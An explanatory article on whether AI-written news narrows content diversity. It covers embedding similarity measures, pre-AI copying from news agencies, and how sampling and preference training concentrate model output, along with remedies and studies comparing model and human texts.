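# Does AI-generated news narrow the range of what is published? The "gravity well" in embedding space and information diversity

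## What does it mean for news to vary less, and how is that measured?

News organisations use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate new text, to draft articles, shorten them and rewrite what other outlets have published. A handful of companies make most of these models, so coverage may become more alike if many outlets use the same few. Much of the case for a plural press depends on outlets differing, because ten news sites are worth more to a reader than one only if they do not all carry essentially the same article.

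Johansen and Baumann (2025), in *Imitating AI agents increase diversity in homogeneous information environments*, illustrate the worry with a "gravity well", a region in a space of possible texts towards which a model's articles drift, whichever outlet's style it is told to imitate. This drift bunches articles together when human coverage is spread out around the region, but spreads them out when human coverage is already tightly clustered away from it.

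To understand the picture, readers need to know what an embedding space is and how tightly news articles were clustered in it before AI was used to write them.

### Articles as points

An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts similar in meaning or style get similar lists. This model is usually different from the one that writes the articles. The numbers can be treated as coordinates, which makes each text a point in a many-dimensional space called the embedding space.

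The usual way to compare two of these points is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the origin to each point. Two arrows in the same direction score 1, whatever their lengths. To calculate the similarity, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. If embeddings had only two numbers, article A might be at (1, 0) and article B at (0.8, 0.6). The sum is then 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Both arrows have length 1, so the similarity is also 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. An article C at (0.6, 0.8) would be much more similar to B, with a score of 0.96, than to A, with a score of 0.6.

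If articles A, B and C cover the same event, their mean within-topic similarity is the average similarity of the three pairs, about 0.79. When it falls, the articles are further apart in embedding space and semantic diversity has increased.

Johansen and Baumann computed this for Denmark, using the articles that its news organisations published online in 2022. Their embedding model accepts at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the median article has 523, so they cut each article into consecutive windows, embedded each window and averaged the results, giving longer windows more weight. Then they took the cosine similarity of every pair of articles on the same topic on the same day, averaged within each topic, and averaged again over topics, so that a minor court case counts as much as an election.

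Comparing only articles on the same topic is essential because embeddings reflect many features of a text at once. Vargas, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding generative AI content with embedding models*, embedded Spanish and Russian news articles together with machine translations of the Russian ones into Spanish. The embeddings varied mainly along three directions, which corresponded to the article's language, its topic, and whether it was original or translated. An average over all the news in a country would therefore mostly reflect the mix of subjects, such as football and budgets. Holding the topic fixed removes most of that effect, but the remaining differences combine facts, angle, wording and style, which the cosine alone does not separate.

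### Higher similarity, lower dispersion, narrower features

People who say that AI "reduces variance" in news can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the simplest sense, news varies less when articles on the same event become more similar on average, so that they are closer together in embedding space. Most readers would understand homogenisation this way, as a fall in the differences between the items of a collection.

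Less obviously, news can also vary less when the dispersion of similarity falls, even if average similarity stays the same. This dispersion is the standard deviation of an article's similarities to the other articles on its topic. Suppose an article has three others on its topic, with similarities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The article at 0.9 is nearly the same text, while the one at 0.5 is quite different. If all three similarities were 0.7, the mean would still be 0.7, but the standard deviation would be zero instead of about 0.16, because there would be no near-copy or outlier.

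Articles can have low dispersion even when they are very different from one another. Three articles at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0 in every pair, but their dispersion is also zero because each is equally unlike the rest. Anyone who reads "lower dispersion" as "more alike" would wrongly conclude that these articles are similar.

Another measure is the spread of countable features across articles. Johansen and Baumann counted words, numbers and named entities (people, organisations and places that a text mentions by name) and scored each article's emotional tone. If an editor cuts every report to 400 words, the reports will barely vary in length, but they may still disagree about what happened. The spread of a feature is also different from its average. If every article on a topic lost five names, the average would fall by five, but the articles would differ in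 their number of names as much as before.

### Diversity of what?

All of this measures differences between texts. The public's interest is in information diversity, which is broader and covers the variety of facts, sources, subjects and viewpoints that people can get or actually see. Media scholars have argued for decades over how to divide information diversity into parts, often without saying which part they were measuring. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 206 articles and found that only a little over half of the empirical studies defined the term.

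One of the most cited ways of dividing up diversity comes from American communications policy. *Deconstructing the diversity principle* (Napoli, 1999) splits it into source, content and exposure diversity. Source diversity concerns who owns the outlets, who produces the material and who works there. It does not cover who gets quoted, which is what a journalist might expect "source" to mean. Content diversity covers formats, the kinds of people who appear, and ideas and viewpoints. Exposure diversity concerns how the audience spreads itself across what is available and how varied each person's selection is.

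Denis McQuail's 1992 account, which Loecherbach and colleagues also found among the most cited, adds two distinctions. The first is between variety within a single outlet (internal diversity) and variety between outlets (external diversity). The second is between content as sent and content as received, which is the same content weighted by the size of the audience it reached.

An embedding measure of the Danish kind could capture only one part of content diversity, which is external diversity, as sent, in the coverage of events that several outlets chose to cover. If one newspaper quotes the minister and another quotes the trade union, the embeddings of their articles should differ somewhat, so the measure can detect some differences in viewpoint. It cannot detect that an event went uncovered, because there are no articles to compare. It also does not measure ownership. If one company bought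 every newspaper in Denmark and the journalists kept writing the same articles, the similarities would stay the same.

Exposure is also missing, because an article with ten readers counts as much as one with a million. *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered* (Napoli, 2011) argued that the abundance of outlets has made the variety on offer less important than what people consume. Studies have been slow to follow. Of the 206 research articles reviewed by Loecherbach and colleagues, 142 looked only at supply and 40 only at exposure.

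McQuail described two standards for judging whether media are diverse enough, and they can conflict. Equality requires that every relevant group get the same share of access to the media, while proportionality requires that coverage match the distribution of groups and opinions in society. A mean similarity of 0.8 does not show whether coverage meets either standard. It is informative only when compared with another number, such as the similarity of the same day's coverage without AI.

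### How alike was the news before AI?

News from different outlets is quite alike, at least in the countries where researchers have measured it. The oldest reason is the news agency. Newspapers jointly set up the first agencies in the 1830s and 1840s to share the cost of foreign reporting. Agencies such as Reuters, AP, AFP and Denmark's Ritzau now supply text on nearly everything to outlets that reprint or adapt it. *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) compared a year of dispatches from the Dutch agency ANP with some 247,000 articles from three national newspapers, in print and online, and one news site. Agency copy had prompted up to 75 per cent of the online articles, and many of those repeated it with little or no editing. The study excluded opinion, lifestyle and regional news, where agencies probably matter less, so agency copy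 probably prompted a smaller share of everything these outlets published.

The web seems to have made newspapers more dependent on news agencies. Welbers and colleagues (2016) found in *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers* that the news agency ANP's influence on political news in Dutch print newspapers grew only slightly between 1996 and 2013, but that online papers relied on it heavily and were highly similar as a result.

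Journalists also copy one another. The communication scholar Pablo Boczkowski spent time in Argentine newsrooms between 2005 and 2007 and analysed 927 print and 1,620 online articles, mainly from the rival dailies *Clarín* and *La Nación*. According to Nieman Lab's *The news we get is McDonald’s* (2010), the papers had assigned one person in the newsroom to monitor competitors' websites, radio transcripts and cable feeds all day and message colleagues about what they found. Those colleagues had to produce six to eight stories a day. Editors took a risk if they missed a rival's story, but not if they repeated it. In *Pablo J. Boczkowski, News at Work*, a review of the resulting book, Weiss (2011) notes that the overlap was in hard news, and that online coverage grew more alike during the day as the sites' staff kept monitoring each other. This evidence comes from only two or three publications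 in one country, but the same incentives exist elsewhere.

The most thorough count is in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, for which Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected about 2.5 million documents that 86 French outlets published online in 2013. They grouped the documents by event, then searched each one for stretches of at least 100 characters identical to something published earlier on the same event. Only 32.6 per cent of the text was original. The median article was 14 per cent original, and 72.8 per cent of articles contained some text from another organisation. Copying was also fast, with a second outlet publishing within about four minutes of the first for a quarter of the events.

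The "a third original" figure describes the big shared stories, not French news as a whole. An event counted only if more than ten documents covered it, and two thirds of the year's documents belonged to no such event. Many of these were local papers' reports on local matters. Much of the copying was also licensed. Without the text taken from news agencies, the average share copied from other outlets drops to about 16 per cent. This suggests much less plagiarism, but readers still see the same agency text on several sites.

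The French method catches only verbatim copying, so a journalist who rewrote a rival's story sentence by sentence would have scored as fully original. This matters here because language models make rewriting easy. A newsroom that switched from pasting agency copy to having a model paraphrase it would score as far more original without gathering any new facts. Embeddings suit this case better because a paraphrase normally stays close to its source text in embedding space.

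The French data also show that what people read can differ considerably from what outlets publish. Cagé and colleagues estimated article views from shares on Facebook and Twitter, and concluded that original content made up between 45 and 61 per cent of what people read online, well above its share of what outlets published. Readers therefore seem to have seen somewhat more variety than a count of articles would suggest.

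### Homogeneous and heterogeneous environments

Outlets already share much of their news, so measuring whether AI makes news more alike requires a baseline, and the answer may depend on which baseline is used. A model can hardly make coverage more uniform by rewriting one of twenty near-identical agency reports, but it could remove a lot of variety by rewriting twenty independently written ones.

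Johansen and Baumann used two versions of the Danish news supply, both written entirely by humans. The homogeneous environment is the news as it was in 2022, including agency copy. It contains 104,761 articles with a mean within-topic similarity of 0.838. For the heterogeneous environment, they removed articles that relied on the news agency Ritzau, which left 51,005 articles with a mean similarity of 0.762. Their simulation starts with these two collections and replaces a share of the articles with AI rewrites.

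The labels are relative, since coverage in the heterogeneous environment is still fairly similar. No country has ever had this news supply, which is what remains of Denmark's after half the articles are removed. Removing agency copy also cut the number of topics from 9,267 to 5,338, and coverage of the lost topics had been especially uniform. On the topics present in both environments, the means are 0.797 and 0.762, a gap of 0.035 instead of 0.076. More than half of the apparent difference between "uniform" and "varied" Danish news therefore comes from which events are left to compare.

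## Why do language models favour typical text?

When a newsroom asks a model to rewrite an agency report, the model usually produces a conventional article, even though millions of different ones would be acceptable. This tendency comes partly from how software picks words from the model's predictions, but more of it seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant.

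### Picking the next word

A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. In the first and longest phase of training, developers adjust the model's probabilities to match a vast collection of mostly human writing. If the match were perfect and the software drew from those probabilities unchanged, the output would vary as much as that writing does. However, most applications change the probabilities before drawing.

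The usual control is temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Suppose three verbs could come next, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Setting T = 0.7 raises each probability to the power of about 1.43, which gives 0.482, 0.179 and 0.037. Dividing these by their sum, 0.698, gives new probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The most likely verb has become more likely, and the least likely has lost almost half its probability. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect.

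This change is small at any one token, but it compounds because it happens at every token. The effect can be measured by the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to predict (formally, e raised to the entropy of the distribution). For the three verbs, it falls from 2.45 to 2.14. If a text contained twenty such choices, the effective number of texts would fall from about 63 million to about 4 million. A news article has hundreds of tokens, although many of them, such as the second half of a minister's name, leave no real choice.

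Many systems also use top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as "nucleus sampling". The software ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.85, it keeps the first two verbs, whose probabilities add up to 0.90. The third verb can no longer be chosen, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

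Developers make this cut because a model cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero. Thousands of unsuitable tokens therefore each keep a small probability, and *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes how drawing from this "unreliable tail" can make text incoherent or unrelated to its subject. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn is one that could really occur. This does not guarantee that every suitable token is kept, so the cut may also remove an apt but unexpected word.

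### Training on what raters like

A model trained only to predict text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further, first on example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements of which answers are better (preference training). In the classic version of preference training, a second model learns to predict the raters' scores, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores, or rewards. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

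Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) for the probability under the starting or "reference" model, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where the average is over answers drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise, and β sets how heavily it counts.

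The best possible π has a simple form. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit into a single average:

−β × average of log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, so that the probabilities π*(y) add up to 1. The objective then becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and equals zero only when π = π*. So the optimum is π*, which weights the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β).

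If raters cared only about quality, this would shift probability towards good answers and leave equally good ones in their old proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also reward familiarity. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before, and find easily read statements more believable. Zhang and colleagues model this "typicality bias" by adding α × log π_ref(y) to the true quality of an answer. Dividing by β and taking the exponential turns the extra term into π_ref(y)^(α/β), and the optimum becomes proportional to

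π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among equally good answers, then, the common ones become more common. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and three such answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 end up at about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This is the temperature formula with T = 0.5, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. The effect is built into the model, so it occurs even when a user leaves the temperature at 1.

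To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. The answer to which a purely predictive model assigned a higher probability tended to get a higher score for helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one such model and 0.65 using another (both ±0.07).

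This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence that they do so by mistake. They may prefer the clearer of two equally correct answers, and clear prose is often predictable. The estimate also cannot be substituted directly into the exponent, because it uses log-probability per token and the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but does not establish its size in any real model.

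### Narrowing without biased raters

Even perfectly fair raters might not save variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the optimum above and ask how much likelier it makes one answer than another. (Mode collapse means that a model's output concentrates on one or a few answers, the "modes", when many would be acceptable.) The ratio is

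π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Two answers might be equally probable under the reference model but have rewards that differ by 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used β. With that value, the exponent is 0.1/0.001 = 100, so the answer with the higher reward becomes e^100 times as likely as the other, a number with 44 digits. A rater might barely notice the difference between the two answers, yet the model would in effect never produce the one with the lower reward.

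When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Whatever the value of β, training therefore doesn't make a rare good answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small model, rewarding it equally for answering "1" or "2". All but one of the ordinary training runs collapsed into a single answer, mostly "1", which the model had favoured from the start. The formula predicts that a moderate initial preference will persist, but not that it will become total, so something in the training process probably added to the collapse.

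*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that had one under the reference model, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true if collapse means that other answers become impossible, but readers will almost never see an answer with a one in e^100 chance of appearing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The two accounts are compatible, because the penalty has little effect when its weight, β, is small.

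### Where the variety is lost

Measurements at each stage of training suggest that most of the loss of diversity happens before preference training, although the discussion above makes it sound like the main cause.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked how diversity changed during the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy after every stage. The study drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including news summarisation, and measured how far apart the answers lay in embedding space. In the version trained to reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62 per cent of the original diversity, preference training removed another 4, and a final round of reinforcement learning restored 4. In the version that answers directly, the same three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 per cent. Both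 versions kept a little more than a third of their original diversity.

Zhang and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. They tested another open model family, Tulu 3, on a poetry task and measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. The score was 45.4 per cent for the original model, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. About 70 per cent of the fall therefore happened before preference training could introduce raters' taste for familiar text. Typicality bias probably contributes to the narrowing, but it was not the largest cause in these models.

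The example answers used to train the Olmo reasoning model all came from two other language models, so the training text was itself narrow, which would explain why they did so much damage. Karouzos and colleagues found a smaller loss of variety in a version trained on examples from more sources, but that version started from the already narrowed one, which makes the two hard to compare. Fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are too varied for the data they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring a model closer to that data by making its output either more or less varied.

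Reinforcement learning alone reduced diversity surprisingly little. Olmo models that skipped the other two stages kept 93 per cent of their diversity on average. They also got between 39 and 50 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems wrong, so they were far from the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse. The formula describes that optimum, and developers usually stop training long before a model reaches it.

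The extra training that narrowed the Olmo models' output also raised their news summaries' win rates, as scored by an AI judge, from between 26 and 48 per cent to between 83 and 95 per cent. Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers, whose disappearance accounted for over 90 per cent of the fall in diversity on one set of programming problems. On a test of following instructions, however, 83 per cent of the fall remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. News rewriting has no set of correct answers to check against, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing there is an improvement.

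The extra training also concentrates token probabilities on fewer options. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared Llama models before and after this training on tasks that included writing news. The effective number of options per token fell by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. It also tended to fall as the text went on, with or without the extra training, because each sentence constrains the next. With so few options, changing the temperature or top-p does little to vary the text.

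### Probable is not the same as central

Two steps fail in the following argument: models favour probable text, probable text is average text, and so articles written by models gather around the average in embedding space.

Text sampled from a language model is not the most probable text it could produce. If you toss a coin weighted to land heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its chance is about 1 in 15 billion trillion. Nearly every real run has between 45 and 75 heads. Similarly, Yang and colleagues show that the average log-probability of a long sampled text settles near the model's average uncertainty at each step, not near the maximum. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* found that text generated by seeking the maximum probability was more probable than what people write, while plain random sampling produced text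 that was less probable.

The other problem is that the probability of a sequence of words is different from its centrality, which depends on where its embedding lies among the others. Suppose a model covers a strike from the employers' side 60 per cent of the time, with an embedding of (1, 0), and from the workers' side 40 per cent of the time, with an embedding of (0, 1). The average of its articles lies at (0.6, 0.4), where there are no articles. Squaring the probabilities and renormalising them, as typicality bias with α = β would, raises the employers' share to 69 per cent. The average similarity between two randomly chosen articles rises from 0.52 to 0.57, so diversity has fallen. This happens because the model produces the employers' version more often, although no article has moved towards the average.

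Experiments confirm that more random wording does not always spread text more widely in embedding space. In the creative writing task of Karouzos and colleagues, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during training, while average distance in embedding space fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained models wrote much the same story in many different words. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models interacted over many rounds at different temperatures. Within a run, meaning usually varied most at intermediate temperatures.

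The mechanisms described so far explain why a model's answers to the same prompt are similar. They do not show that articles rewritten from different sources should drift towards one shared region of embedding space. A rewriting prompt contains a whole article, and its facts and angle limit what the model can write. The model's tendencies could pull every rewrite in the same direction or leave each one close to its source, and only measurements on news can show which happens.

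### What restores variety, and at what price

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, but while it adds variety, it raises the chances of bad tokens along with good ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found two obstacles. First, the models put most of the probability on a few good tokens even when many should be equally likely. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Second, good and bad tokens are mixed together further down the ranking, so any cut-off that lets in more good ones lets in bad ones too. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the losses multiply. If almost every text must stay valid, the share of valid texts that temperature can effectively reach shrinks exponentially with the number of real choices.

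They also measured how much variety the usual methods miss. For the first two tokens of each answer, they allowed only tokens that an AI judge had found to lead to acceptable text. Diversity in embedding space reached 0.40, compared with 0.25 for top-p and 0.33 for the best standard cut-off, even after they had tuned the standard methods. So the model does assign probability to more varied acceptable text, but software that uses only the ranking of tokens cannot select it without also letting in bad tokens. This matters more for news than for poems, since a bad token may be a wrong name or number.

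Other methods get more variety for the same loss of quality. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) blended a model's weights from before and after its extra training, which worked better than adjusting the temperature in most settings. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models reason in a mixture of languages. At a temperature of 1.0, this gave about as much diversity as reasoning in English at 2.0.

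Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs only a different prompt. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for five, each with its probability, and can specify that every probability should be below, say, 0.10. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is the best-known joke when the user asks for one joke, but a spread of jokes when the user asks for a distribution.

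In creative writing, this raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompts. After preference training, the Tulu 3 model kept about two thirds of its original diversity with this method, compared with under a quarter when prompted directly. Human raters also found the outputs more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems. The basic version reduced quality somewhat, though less in larger models, and factual accuracy stayed about the same.

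Much of the gain may come simply from asking for several answers at once. In the same human ratings, a plain request for a list of jokes scored 2.93, almost as high. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many correct answers. Within 100 attempts, an ordinary request for many answers covered 92.8 per cent of the correct answers, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6 per cent.

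Tests on newer models have had mixed results. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write mathematics problems and comments on pupils' essays. They tried verbalized sampling and a similar prompt for a deliberately diverse set. Together these cut average embedding similarity by 28 per cent, but the texts remained 27 per cent more alike than those written by teachers and curriculum authors. With verbalized sampling, Gemini's mathematics problems had an average similarity of 0.342, slightly lower than the 0.347 for human-written problems. Yet across the models in the study, 64 per cent of problems still required only computation, compared with 81 per cent under ordinary prompts and 49 per cent of human-written problems. Much of the added variety was in numbers and vocabulary, and tasks such as analysing someone else's reasoning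 remained as rare as before.

Poems and school exercises are not much like a rewritten news report, where the model works from documents. The closest evidence comes from *DIVERGE* (2026), which studied systems that look up sources before answering open-ended questions. It found that simply adding diversity prompts to these systems gave unsatisfactory results.

The largest measured gains come from changing the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING). The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which of them mean the same. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In a smaller example with four jokes about programming, if two use the same pun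 on "bug", those two score 2/3 and the others score 1. The method multiplies this score by the ordinary quality reward, so a good answer gets a lower reward if it repeats another one, and an original but poor answer still gets a low reward.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the number of distinct answers per prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while DARLING raised it to 5.49. DARLING also improved quality more, raising the model's win rate on a standard test of helpfulness from 31.9 per cent to 55.2 per cent, compared with 48.7 per cent for ordinary training. When asked four times where to buy a leather wallet, a larger Llama model named Amazon every time before DARLING training. Afterwards it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so these results show that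 further training need not narrow a model's range of answers. They do not show that DARLING recovers all the diversity lost in those earlier stages.

Whether a remedy appears to work can also depend on how diversity is measured. GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted rewards so that all sufficiently good answers would become equally likely at the optimum. On a chat model, one version raised the number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 before training to 4.62, while ordinary methods lowered it slightly. But diversity in embedding space fell from 0.220 to 0.193, the same as with ordinary training.

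A newsroom that rents a model from a large company cannot change the rewards used to train it or merge its weights with another model's. The newsroom can rewrite its prompts and sometimes adjust the temperature, but these remedies work less well.

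## Do texts written by language models resemble one another more than human texts do?

In most direct comparisons, texts written by language models resemble one another more than human texts do. The size of the difference depends on what researchers compare (grammar, plots or arguments) and on who wrote the human texts. Only a few of these comparisons use news.

### News text

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, gave language models the first 180 words of more than half a million English news articles and had them write the rest. They did something similar with Wikipedia articles and a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They compared the grammar of the generated texts with that of the originals. For each sentence, software counted the different types of phrase and the different types of grammatical relation, and measured how deeply phrases were nested and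 how far the sentence branched to the left (as it does when a whole clause serves as the subject). They also scored each article's reading difficulty.

News articles written by Meta's Llama varied less than the human-written ones on all five measures. The human articles had a long tail of unusually complex cases on four of the measures, and Llama's tail was shorter on three of those four.

Length might explain a little of this. Llama 2's articles averaged 718 words and the originals 535, and an average over a longer text tends to vary less, which would affect the reading scores. But the other four measures apply to single sentences, which were about equally long in both sets.

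The averages shifted too, and the models exaggerated the grammatical differences between genres. Llama's news and Wikipedia articles were mostly more complex than the originals, while its forum answers, already a simple genre, were mostly about as complex as the originals or simpler. Llama also added quotations attributed to famous people, such as Warren Buffett and David Cameron, that the original articles did not contain.

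Newer models may produce even less varied text. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with news text from two generations of models. The newspaper's grammar and vocabulary were as varied in 2025 as in 2023. The newer, instruction-trained models were much less varied than the older ones, especially in vocabulary.

### Arguments in opinion essays

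Grammar is a poor guide to a text's content. The most detailed comparison of content, *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), uses opinion essays. It includes 1,039 human responses from 195 debates in the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, where several invited writers answered the same question, and 448 longer responses from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax, wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

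Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay and compared pairs of arguments within each debate. It labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and the first two labels counted as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and Gemini's labels agreed with each researcher's on whether there was a match 93 per cent of the time.

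An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in its group. Since larger groups offer more chances of a match, Kim and colleagues calculated how often an argument would be unique in a random sample of fixed size. If an argument has d matches in a group of n, the probability that a sample of m containing it includes none of them is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose nine people write essays and one of them shares an argument with one other. In samples of five, that argument has a score of C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or 0.5. The unique rate of a group is the average of these scores.

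In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers agreed, while others wrote about hand washing, religious purification and how standards differ between cultures.

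In 77 per cent of cases, at least one human writer in the same debate had made much the same argument as the model. The models took a strong position in 63 per cent of their essays on yes-or-no questions, compared with 76 per cent of human essays.

Each model wrote as many *New York Times* essays as there were human writers in the debate, but Kim and colleagues based the 3.4 per cent on one representative argument per model. Choosing one argument per model probably removed any unusual argument that a model made only once, whereas every unusual human argument counted. The figure therefore measures how rarely one model's typical answer differs from those of the other four, not how rarely individual essays differ. Using one randomly chosen essay per model might well have given a higher number.

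The human baseline also sets a high standard for diversity, since editors presumably choose debate contributors who disagree. Nine randomly chosen readers would probably repeat one another more often.

Memorisation is a less likely explanation. Some of the six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 onwards took place after some models' training data ended. For these six forums, 84.0 per cent of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models' arguments.

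#### Asking for variety

Kim and colleagues also asked each model to write a whole set of essays at once and to vary the arguments as widely as possible. This greatly increased the share of unique main arguments, which ranged from 45 per cent for GPT to 82 per cent for Gemini, higher than the human figure.

But Gemini's varied arguments were often not the ones people had made. Each model typically produced only 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments, and 40 to 52 per cent of its own arguments matched none made by a human writer in the debate. Together, the five models produced 74 per cent of the human arguments, including almost every argument made by several people but only about two thirds of those made by a single writer. The arguments most likely to go missing are therefore the unusual ones that only one person would think of, which may be part of what makes a plural press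 valuable.

The models also gave similar reasons. In 16 debates where people and models shared a main argument, 41.0 per cent of the humans' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. Asking the models for variety raised their figure to 22.9 per cent. People more often cited a particular case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to cite general principles and unnamed "research". The models' essays moved from supporting an argument to proposing a solution more than twice as often as people's essays did.

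#### What the raters preferred

Six automatic evaluators rated the essays in the study. Two were reward models trained on human preferences, and the others included language models acting as judges. All six rated essays with common arguments higher than essays with unique ones, in 59 to 75 per cent of debates, although one of these results was not statistically significant. When a person and a model had made the same main argument, five of the six rated the model's essay higher in at least 89 per cent of debates. The sixth, a reward model for creative writing, rated the model's essay higher about half the time.

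These results matter mainly because developers use similar evaluators to train models, which could make common arguments even more common. They don't show what readers would prefer.

### Stories, and a contrary result on essays

The same pattern appears in fiction. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared human stories from a Reddit writing forum with stories that models wrote from the same prompts. The human stories were consistently less alike than the models' stories, as measured by embeddings of their narrative components. Commercial models could write individual stories that resembled human ones, but their stories varied less than the human stories did.

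A reader who sees only one generated story cannot notice what it shares with others. *Echoes in AI* (2025), a study of repeated plot elements, describes a case in which 16 of 100 generated texts used a bakery as a landmark. Such repetitions occur at every level, from single words to plot turns, and not always in the same order. Counting how many different words the texts use cannot reveal the more abstract repetitions.

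*emb-diversity* (2026), which introduces a tool for measuring diversity, seems to contradict these findings. It compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model-written ones on the same topics. Under an embedding model trained to capture meaning, the average distance between two essays was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model-written ones. Under an embedding model trained to capture style, it was 0.348 for the human essays and only 0.089 for the model-written ones.

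The difference in style is striking, but the equal average distance in meaning is less informative than it looks. An average as large as 0.82 suggests that most pairs were about different topics, so the figure mainly reflects the range of topics, which was the same in both collections.

### Do different models write alike?

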